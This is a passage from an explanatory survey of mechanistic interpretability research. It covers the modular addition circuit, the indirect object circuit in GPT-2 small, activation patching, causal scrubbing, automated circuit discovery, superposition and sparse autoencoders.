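$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

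ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron in effect contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues used this explanation to bound the MLP's error without running every pair of inputs.

Proofs can also help decide between competing explanations. In 2024, Stander and others studied the same kind of group networks as Chughtai and colleagues and concluded that they used a different algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had overlooked, and couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from either explanation alone. Their explanation partly reconciled the two. For networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, it gave a proof three times as fast as running every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Chughtai and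 colleagues' explanation was incomplete even though they had supported it with much the same kinds of evidence as the original work on addition, including ablations.

### Why this left language models open

Nobody designed the trigonometric algorithm, and researchers found it by studying a trained network. This is strong evidence that networks can learn algorithms people can understand, and it partly answers Casper's complaint that researchers guess an algorithm and then look for it. But the researchers who found it had advantages they wouldn't have with a language model. They knew the right answer to every input, could run the network on all 12,769 inputs, and were studying a network that did only one thing.

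They also knew the relevant mathematics, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much that matters. Researchers had analysed networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime with the transform that suits addition, so the networks seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. Every remainder except zero is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents, and once researchers described the networks in terms of exponents, they found only a few frequencies. Nobody knows what the right transform would be for a concept such as deception, which is close to what the theorists had been arguing.

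Grokking itself may not carry over either. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new examples at every step, its training and test loss fell together, with no memorising phase, but it learned individual digits of the answer quite suddenly. Large language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, so sudden learning is probably more relevant to them than delayed generalisation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that even for modular addition, earlier work hadn't fully explained why training arrives at sines and cosines.

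Nanda and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such analysis would scale to large models, or whether understandable explanations exist for everything those models do. Their analysis of a one-layer network had taken a great deal of manual effort. They thought it fairly plausible that researchers would recover only fragments of larger models and interpret those fragments by analogy with small models, as had happened with induction heads.

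## Whether a behaviour can be traced to a circuit

A language model does too many things for anyone to reverse-engineer it the way Nanda and colleagues did with a model trained on modular addition. Researchers usually choose one behaviour and look for the circuit behind it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt, and it uses sentences like the one about Mary and John that Casper later tried to vary.

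Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Picking the name that isn't repeated would give this answer. In a 2023 conference paper, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research investigated whether the model does something like this, and which of its 144 attention heads are involved.

### Swapping activations between two sentences

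Their main tools were forms of activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the simplest form, in which researchers run the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
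3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researchers overwrite the output of one attention head with its stored value from the clean run.

If the prediction moves back towards "Mary", the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. The usual measure is the difference between the two names' logits:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

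Across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small had an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, and it preferred that name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure picks out the heads that help choose between the names. Researchers then express the effect of a patch as a fraction:

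$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if the difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, a patch that brings it to −1.4 has restored 30% of the behaviour.

This doesn't show how the head had its effect. A head in layer 8 might write "Mary" straight into the output, or change where a head in layer 9 attends. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing only what one component sends to another. Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, from a corrupted sentence into the original. The corrupted sentence had three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". To test whether head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8, counting from zero) affects the query of head 9.9, they would proceed as follows.

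1. Run the model on both sentences and store all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with every attention head frozen at its original value, except 8.6, which gets its value from the corrupted sentence.
3. Record the query that head 9.9 would form under these conditions.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replace only that query, let everything after it respond normally, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

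### Working backwards from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the output and looked for the heads that affect the logits directly. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favoured the right name. They then looked for the heads that affect those three, and worked back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
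| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal to the final "to" and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
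| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Move names when the regular name movers are missing |

They tested several of these descriptions separately. For example, if the name movers copy whatever they attend to, their weights should turn a name in the residual stream into a high logit for the same name. That name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

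The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two kinds of information: which name appears twice, and where its first occurrence is. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names or a different order. The results roughly fit

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 if the information is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the name is a random one. The model therefore depends more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself, which nobody could have learned from the rule alone. The induction heads were also doing an unfamiliar job. They helped the model avoid a repeated name, whereas their known function is to predict that a sequence will repeat.

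### Three scores for a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. A circuit is faithful if its average logit difference is close to the full model's. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

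A circuit can be faithful and still omit something important. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either one would pass the faithfulness test alone, but an explanation that mentions only one would be wrong about what happens when someone removes it. Completeness therefore requires that for every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, removing $K$ has about the same effect on the circuit as on the model, so that

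$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The gap was small when they removed random sets or entire classes. But when they built up sets one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say why they mattered.

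The third criterion, minimality, requires each part to affect the result once some set of other parts is missing. Every head met this criterion, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, about half the size, that left out the negative and backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, even though they knew the missing heads were involved. Leaving out the negative heads probably improved its faithfulness score, because those heads work against the right answer. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or classes of heads.

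The study also covered only attention heads and left open what the MLPs contribute. GPT-2 small could still do the task after the researchers removed almost any single MLP, but not after they removed all the MLPs after the first layer.

Wang and colleagues then used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating the right answer should lead it to make more mistakes. They added a sentence about Mary's day after the one in which John and Mary go to the store and before the one in which John gives someone milk. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added sentence alone didn't cause the errors. This is the sort of evidence Casper wanted, although Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these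 passages without knowing the circuit. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a video discussion with three of the researchers, Nanda counted the circuit as perhaps the third well-understood one in a real model.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score shows that a set of heads is nearly sufficient for a task, but not that each head does what the researchers think it does. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test for both. Researchers first specify a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter, what each computes, and which parts feed into which. The test then replaces activations in every way the hypothesis implies should be harmless.

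Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), replacing A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4) should not change the output, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Replacing C's activation with the one from any other input should not change the output either.

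1. Choose a random input from the dataset.
2. Start at the output. For each important component that feeds into it, choose another random input on which that component should compute the same thing.
3. For all the components that should be irrelevant, use activations from a random input.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each important component, back to the input.
5. Run the model with all these replacements at once, average over many inputs, and compare the result with the model's normal performance.

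Setting a component's activations to zero is a cruder test than replacing them with activations from other inputs. Later layers may depend on the component's usual value even if that value contains no information about the current input. Replacement keeps the activations in their normal range and removes only their connection to the current input.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. A broad hypothesis about which heads pass what information to the output, with details about two of them, recovered 88% of the performance. When the researchers also specified how the third head gets its information, this fell to 72%. They also tested the standard account of induction heads on ordinary text, in a model with two layers of attention, and it recovered only 35%. They raised this to 86% by revising the account in several ways, such as letting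 the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The simple account correctly predicts what the heads do with repeated random tokens, but it leaves out much of what they do with normal language.

A wrong hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the method can't show which of them a component detects. A hypothesis that ignores parts of the model that work against the right answer may also score too well, much as the smaller circuit did in GPT-2 small. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

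Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote a few months later that he no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. In a later review, he concluded that the work's main contribution had been negative results, which had led Redwood to abandon interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and suggested judging methods by how much they help with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had been useful on toy models, and that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under it. These views could both be correct, since Shlegeris's doubts concerned larger models.

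### An algorithm for finding circuits

Finding the indirect object circuit took a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at the paper's level of detail.

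1. Start with a graph $H$ that contains every edge, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Begin at the output. For each edge into the current node, temporarily replace what it carries with its value from a corrupted input. Call the resulting graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Remove the edge permanently if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

4. Move to the next node back, and continue until reaching the input.

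Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the graph's predictions are from the full model's. A higher threshold removes more edges.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five component types in the published circuit. On the indirect object task, it found nine heads in eight minutes on one graphics processor, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered them, but also added heads that weren't in the published circuit.

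Conmy and colleagues then varied the threshold and scored how well ACDC separated the edges of each published circuit from the model's other edges. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They tried both the divergence and the measure earlier researchers had used for each task. The third task here is the docstring task, in which a small model completes the description of a Python function.

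| Task | Score with divergence | Score with the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Greater number | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The indirect object task's own measure is the logit difference. Removing negative name mover heads increases this difference, so an algorithm that selects for a high difference will discard them. The divergence between the circuit's output and the model's at least penalises a circuit for being more confident than the model.

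The scores also depend on the published circuits being right. In the docstring task, the full model favours the correct answer by an average of 0.48 logits, but the published circuit, as Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it, favours a wrong answer by 1.6. ACDC therefore got its highest score for reproducing a circuit that can't do the task by itself. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the circuits people have identified probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

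They also ran the methods on networks with scrambled weights, which shouldn't contain a circuit for the task. All the methods matched the real network better than the scrambled one. But two older methods they had adapted for comparison could partly fit the scrambled network too, which suggests those methods are more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid depending on circuits identified by people by building a network whose workings they know in advance. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

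Tracr can convert a program that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x" into a transformer. For the input a, x, b, x, the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter as an "x" or not, then averages the marks over all positions up to the current one. The first operation works on each position separately, so Tracr converts it into an MLP. The second combines information from several positions, so it becomes an attention head. Tracr also determines which values each variable can take, arranges the operations in layers, and gives every variable its own part of the residual stream. The stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 represent the input and the other two hold the marks and the fractions.

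Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on this network and on one that reverses a list. ACDC recovered both known circuits perfectly when they replaced activations with zeros. The scores fell to 0.68 and 0.20, respectively, when they used activations from corrupted inputs, which had worked better on the language tasks. On the indirect object task, which uses a real language model, switching from corrupted inputs to zeros reduced the score from 0.87 to 0.54, which is close to chance.

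A method that fails on compiled networks has a clear problem, but one that succeeds may still fail on a trained network, where features overlap and several parts may do the same job. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training them to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and represented the less important remaining features in overlapping directions.

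### When other heads take over

Removing a component can fail to show that a behaviour depends on it, because the rest of the network may compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which led them to discover the backup name movers. One of the two negative heads also began to push the output towards the correct name.

They suspected dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, another partly compensated.

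Other components can compensate when one is removed, so someone who removes a component and sees little change might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it. Path patching avoids part of this problem. Wang and colleagues froze the other heads when they measured each head's direct effect on the logits, so none of them could compensate. Removing an entire class of heads together also helps. But with either method, researchers must decide whether they want to know what a component normally does or what the model would do without it, and in GPT-2 small the answers differ greatly.

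### Waking a dormant direction

A feature may be a direction that covers many neurons, so researchers also patch single directions and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let $v$ be a direction of length one, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the sizes of two inputs' activations along it. Patching from A into B changes B's activation to

$$\mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the model can then behave as though B had the feature from A even when $v$ does not represent that feature.

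Their argument combines two directions. The first differs between the inputs, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second could change the output, but it has the same value on both inputs, so it normally plays no part in distinguishing them. Suppose an activation's values along the two are (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B, and take $v$ to be the diagonal between them, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $p_A - p_B = \sqrt{2}$, and the patched activation is

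$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second value was 0 on both inputs and is now 1. The patch has changed the output through a pathway that neither input used.

This can easily happen in MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small converts 3,072 neuron values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the MLP's output. For example, Makelov and colleagues searched an MLP layer for the direction with the strongest effect on the indirect object task. They found one that seemed to represent the positions of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the published circuit. The same effect may explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

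These results could also mean that the MLP contains two real representations of the feature whose effects normally cancel, in which case patching along one of them would reveal something that was already there. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible but consider it unlikely, because it would have to happen in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature.

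They don't reject patching single directions in general. When they searched the residual stream instead, they found a direction for name position that agreed with the known circuit and passed further tests of its role. They think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. But this success relied on a circuit that other researchers had already worked out, so the method is weakest when the circuit isn't yet known.

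### Different corruptions, different circuits

Zhang and Nanda examined the choices researchers make before patching, including how to corrupt the input. Some researchers swap a key word for a similar one, as in the example with "John" and "Mary", while others add random noise to the word's embedding. On the indirect object task, the two methods picked out different sets of heads.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. On clean sentences, the name movers put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the other name. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference recovered completely in the sentences with a swapped name, but only about halfway in those with noise. They recommend swapping words rather than adding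 noise where possible.

The choice of measure also affects which heads a researcher finds. In the corrupted sentences, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 3% on average. A negative name mover can't reduce this by more than three percentage points, so a researcher who measures probability may overlook it. One of the two negative heads was missing from the results for this reason. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which has no lower limit. This is compatible with the poor results that Conmy and colleagues got from it, because the logit difference is a good measure of what one head does but a bad target for an algorithm that decides which heads to keep.

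All the heads that Zhang and Nanda found were already in the published circuit. The methods revealed different parts of it, and most missed at least two of the three name movers. When the researchers changed the first two names instead of the third, almost every method found all three name movers. Changing the third name shows where the model tracks which name is repeated, while changing the first two shows where it handles the names themselves. The results therefore differ partly because the two changes test different things. A circuit found with only one kind of change is likely to be incomplete, which is a good reason to try several.

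### What later tests have found

In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they matched the model, so those edges were probably unnecessary.

Recent work has paid more attention to whether researchers would find the same circuit again. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping the examples that define a behaviour for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and cites a 2025 finding that paraphrasing the prompts has this effect on one widely used discovery method. The wording also affects the results when researchers test a circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit for the indirect object task had a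 faithfulness score of 0.07 on the two-person sentences it came from and −0.62 on sentences with three people.

Some circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in GPT-2 and three newer models. The researchers repeated the search with three sets of examples for each model, and each model's circuits overlapped by 80% to 100%. The circuits were also far more faithful than random sets of edges of the same size. This is good evidence that the method found something real, but it is easy to outperform random edges, and new examples chosen in the same way are a weaker test than new wording.

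A harder test is to compare a circuit with other plausible circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several automatic methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on new prompts. There were signs of this problem in 2022 with Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit, but the two circuits in that comparison differed in size. The newer result shows that faithfulness can be misleading even when circuits are the same size, so a high score alone isn't enough to show that a circuit is the right one.

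The indirect object circuit is also becoming less useful as a test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that appears to rediscover it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including its main classes of heads and some of their exact positions, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic.

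Barez and colleagues describe growing demands for interpretability claims that other researchers can reproduce and could prove wrong. A convincing test of a circuit would start with a trained network in which someone else has planted a mechanism, so that the right answer is known but hidden from the investigators. The investigators would choose their corruption method and metric in advance, and would need to find much the same circuit when the prompts were reworded. The circuit would then have to predict the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, including its mistakes, better than rival circuits of the same size. Finally, an opponent would try to find parts whose removal affects the circuit and the network differently. Wang and colleagues' circuit predicted some unfamiliar mistakes but failed this last test when they tried it themselves.

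## Whether the units are neurons or directions

Most of the circuits found in language models consist of attention heads. Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small needs its MLPs to pick out the indirect object, but did not explain what the MLPs do. Explaining that requires units smaller than a layer. Neurons are the obvious candidate, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. In a small model at Anthropic, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text, and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers). A monitor on this neuron would be triggered by all four, and deleting the neuron would affect all four. Neurons like this were also a serious problem for Olah's plan to list and check every feature.

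Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes others. For example, a network might have no more features than neurons but store them in directions that don't line up with the neurons. Features at right angles are fairly easy to separate, but in superposition there are more features than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

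### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition occurs in very small networks and explained why. In one experiment, a network receives the values of five features but can store only two numbers. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to recover all five values from the two numbers:

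$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $x$ holds the five values, $h$ the two stored numbers, and $x'$ the recovered values. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, and $b$ holds one adjustable constant per feature. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

If the features are present most of the time, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three. But when each feature is present only 5% of the time and all are equally important, it stores all five in directions that form a regular pentagon.

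The network reads a feature by multiplying the stored vector by that feature's direction. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If each direction has length one, a feature with a value of 1 adds $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ to its neighbours' readings and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$ to the other two. The table gives the readings for such features before the constant and the ReLU.

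| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves two errors of 0.31. A negative $b$ can remove these too by acting as a threshold. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading would reduce the reading for feature 1 to 0.69, so the network also has to lengthen its directions. If it makes every product 1.45 times as large and subtracts 0.45, the reading for feature 1 is 1 and the readings for its neighbours are 0. But a feature with a value of 0.5 now gives a reading of only 0.28, and any value below 0.31 gives a reading of 0. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks used only a slight threshold and so kept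 some of the noise.

Two features at once can cause worse errors. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the highest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. But if each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is present about 20% of the time and two or more only about 2% of the time. Storing all five features therefore helps the network whenever one of them appears, and the overlap rarely causes these worse errors. This depends on the ReLU, because without it negative readings also count as errors, and storing more features than there are dimensions never gives a net benefit.

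The features of language are probably far sparser than 5%. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contain information about people who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. They also showed that small networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. Many neurons in these networks responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to others. Researchers had seen something similar in language models, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their results would carry over to real networks.

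### Separating the features with a second network

One way to deal with superposition would be to train models that don't have it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that Anthropic had tried this and given up. The researchers could prevent superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A to D, and each determines the next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model is right whenever A occurs but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it turns on for A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The average losses are

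$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

so training favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

Bricken and colleagues instead took an ordinary model and separated its features afterwards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Let $x$ now be the activations at one point in the model, such as the values of all the neurons in an MLP. The encoder calculates how strongly each learned feature is present, and the decoder uses these strengths to reconstruct the activations:

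$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes fewer features active but worsens the reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise tiny strengths combined with very long directions could avoid the penalty. Training the autoencoder requires a large number of activations but no labels.

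The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the activations of two neurons are (0.31, 0.95), which is direction 2, and let $b_d = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Each description in the table reconstructs the activations exactly, apart from rounding.

| Description | Sum of strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 × neuron 1 + 0.95 × neuron 2 | 1.26 | 0.126 |
| 1.62 × direction 1 + 1.62 × direction 3 | 3.24 | 0.324 |
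| 1 × direction 2 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

The penalty favours the description with one feature. An encoder with the multiplier of 1.45 and the threshold of 0.45 from the earlier example would produce it, with a strength of 1 for feature 2 and 0 for the others. Training would settle on a slightly lower strength for feature 2. At 0.95, the reconstruction error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a total of 0.0975, compared with 0.1 at a strength of 1. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of the features it finds.

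The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong features. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times direction 2. Reporting feature 2 alone gives a penalty of 0.062, while the correct description gives a penalty of 0.2. This should happen less often with many dimensions and very rare features. But training uses no information about what the rest of the model does with the activations, so researchers have to test separately whether the model uses the features.

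### The two studies of 2023

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the method worked on language models. Using an automatic scoring approach that OpenAI had recently applied to neurons, they found the features easier to interpret than the directions that comparable methods produced. The features also let them identify more precisely which parts of the activations were responsible for a behaviour. Training the autoencoders took orders of magnitude less computation than training the models. The researchers hoped their work was a step towards enumerative safety.

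Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a smaller model in October. The model was a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, which they considered the simplest language model they "profoundly don't understand". They trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and focused on one with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. They excluded from the analysis about 460 features that were never or almost never active.

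One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron matched this feature, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part of it. The researchers trained a second model from different random starting weights, and an autoencoder trained on that model found a very similar feature.

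The researchers picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to analyse, so they also checked more typical ones. One of them rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations. Features had a median score of 12, where anything above 8 was fairly interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

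Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron and used it to predict new activations, and did significantly better on features. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens each unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence that the model uses the features than predicting activations is, because the autoencoder had no access to the features' effects on the output. The researchers also shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make sense of the rest, so the structure they found in the real model didn't come from the text alone.

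To see how much the features left out, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provides, or 94.5% with 131,072 features. As Greenblatt had argued about circuits, a model can be much less capable even when such percentages are high. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying a circuit may require autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

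When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, it wrote that the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". This was plausible if larger autoencoders would find only more of the same kind of feature, but the study had already raised a scientific question about what the autoencoders were finding.

### How many features there are

Base64 is a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits. The autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for it, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Of the three features in the 4,096-feature autoencoder, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for such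 a feature, which is a good argument for a method that doesn't need a list of concepts in advance.

Splitting is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that an unlimited autoencoder would find, and that smaller autoencoders merge similar ones. On this view, a small autoencoder provides a useful summary. But the features may instead keep splitting, in which case the size of the autoencoder determines where one feature ends and another begins.

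Another fault, feature absorption, makes single features unreliable as detectors. When a specific feature already accounts for an activation, the penalty discourages the autoencoder from also using a more general one, so a general feature for Arabic script might not respond to a word that has its own feature. Bricken and colleagues saw something like this when their main Arabic feature did not respond to the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), but another Arabic feature did. Missed cases could matter much more if the feature were for deception.

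Autoencoders also leave an error term, the part of the activations they can't reconstruct, and nobody can interpret it. Supervised methods often do better on practical tasks. These problems gave researchers a reason to check whether neurons were as bad a unit of analysis as they had assumed. The problems don't show that superposition is wrong, because the hypothesis could be right even if autoencoders are a flawed way to find the features.

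### The return to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to make a verb agree with its subject, for example by preferring "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons preserved the preference almost perfectly. They concluded that circuits made from neurons can be as small as those made from autoencoder features.

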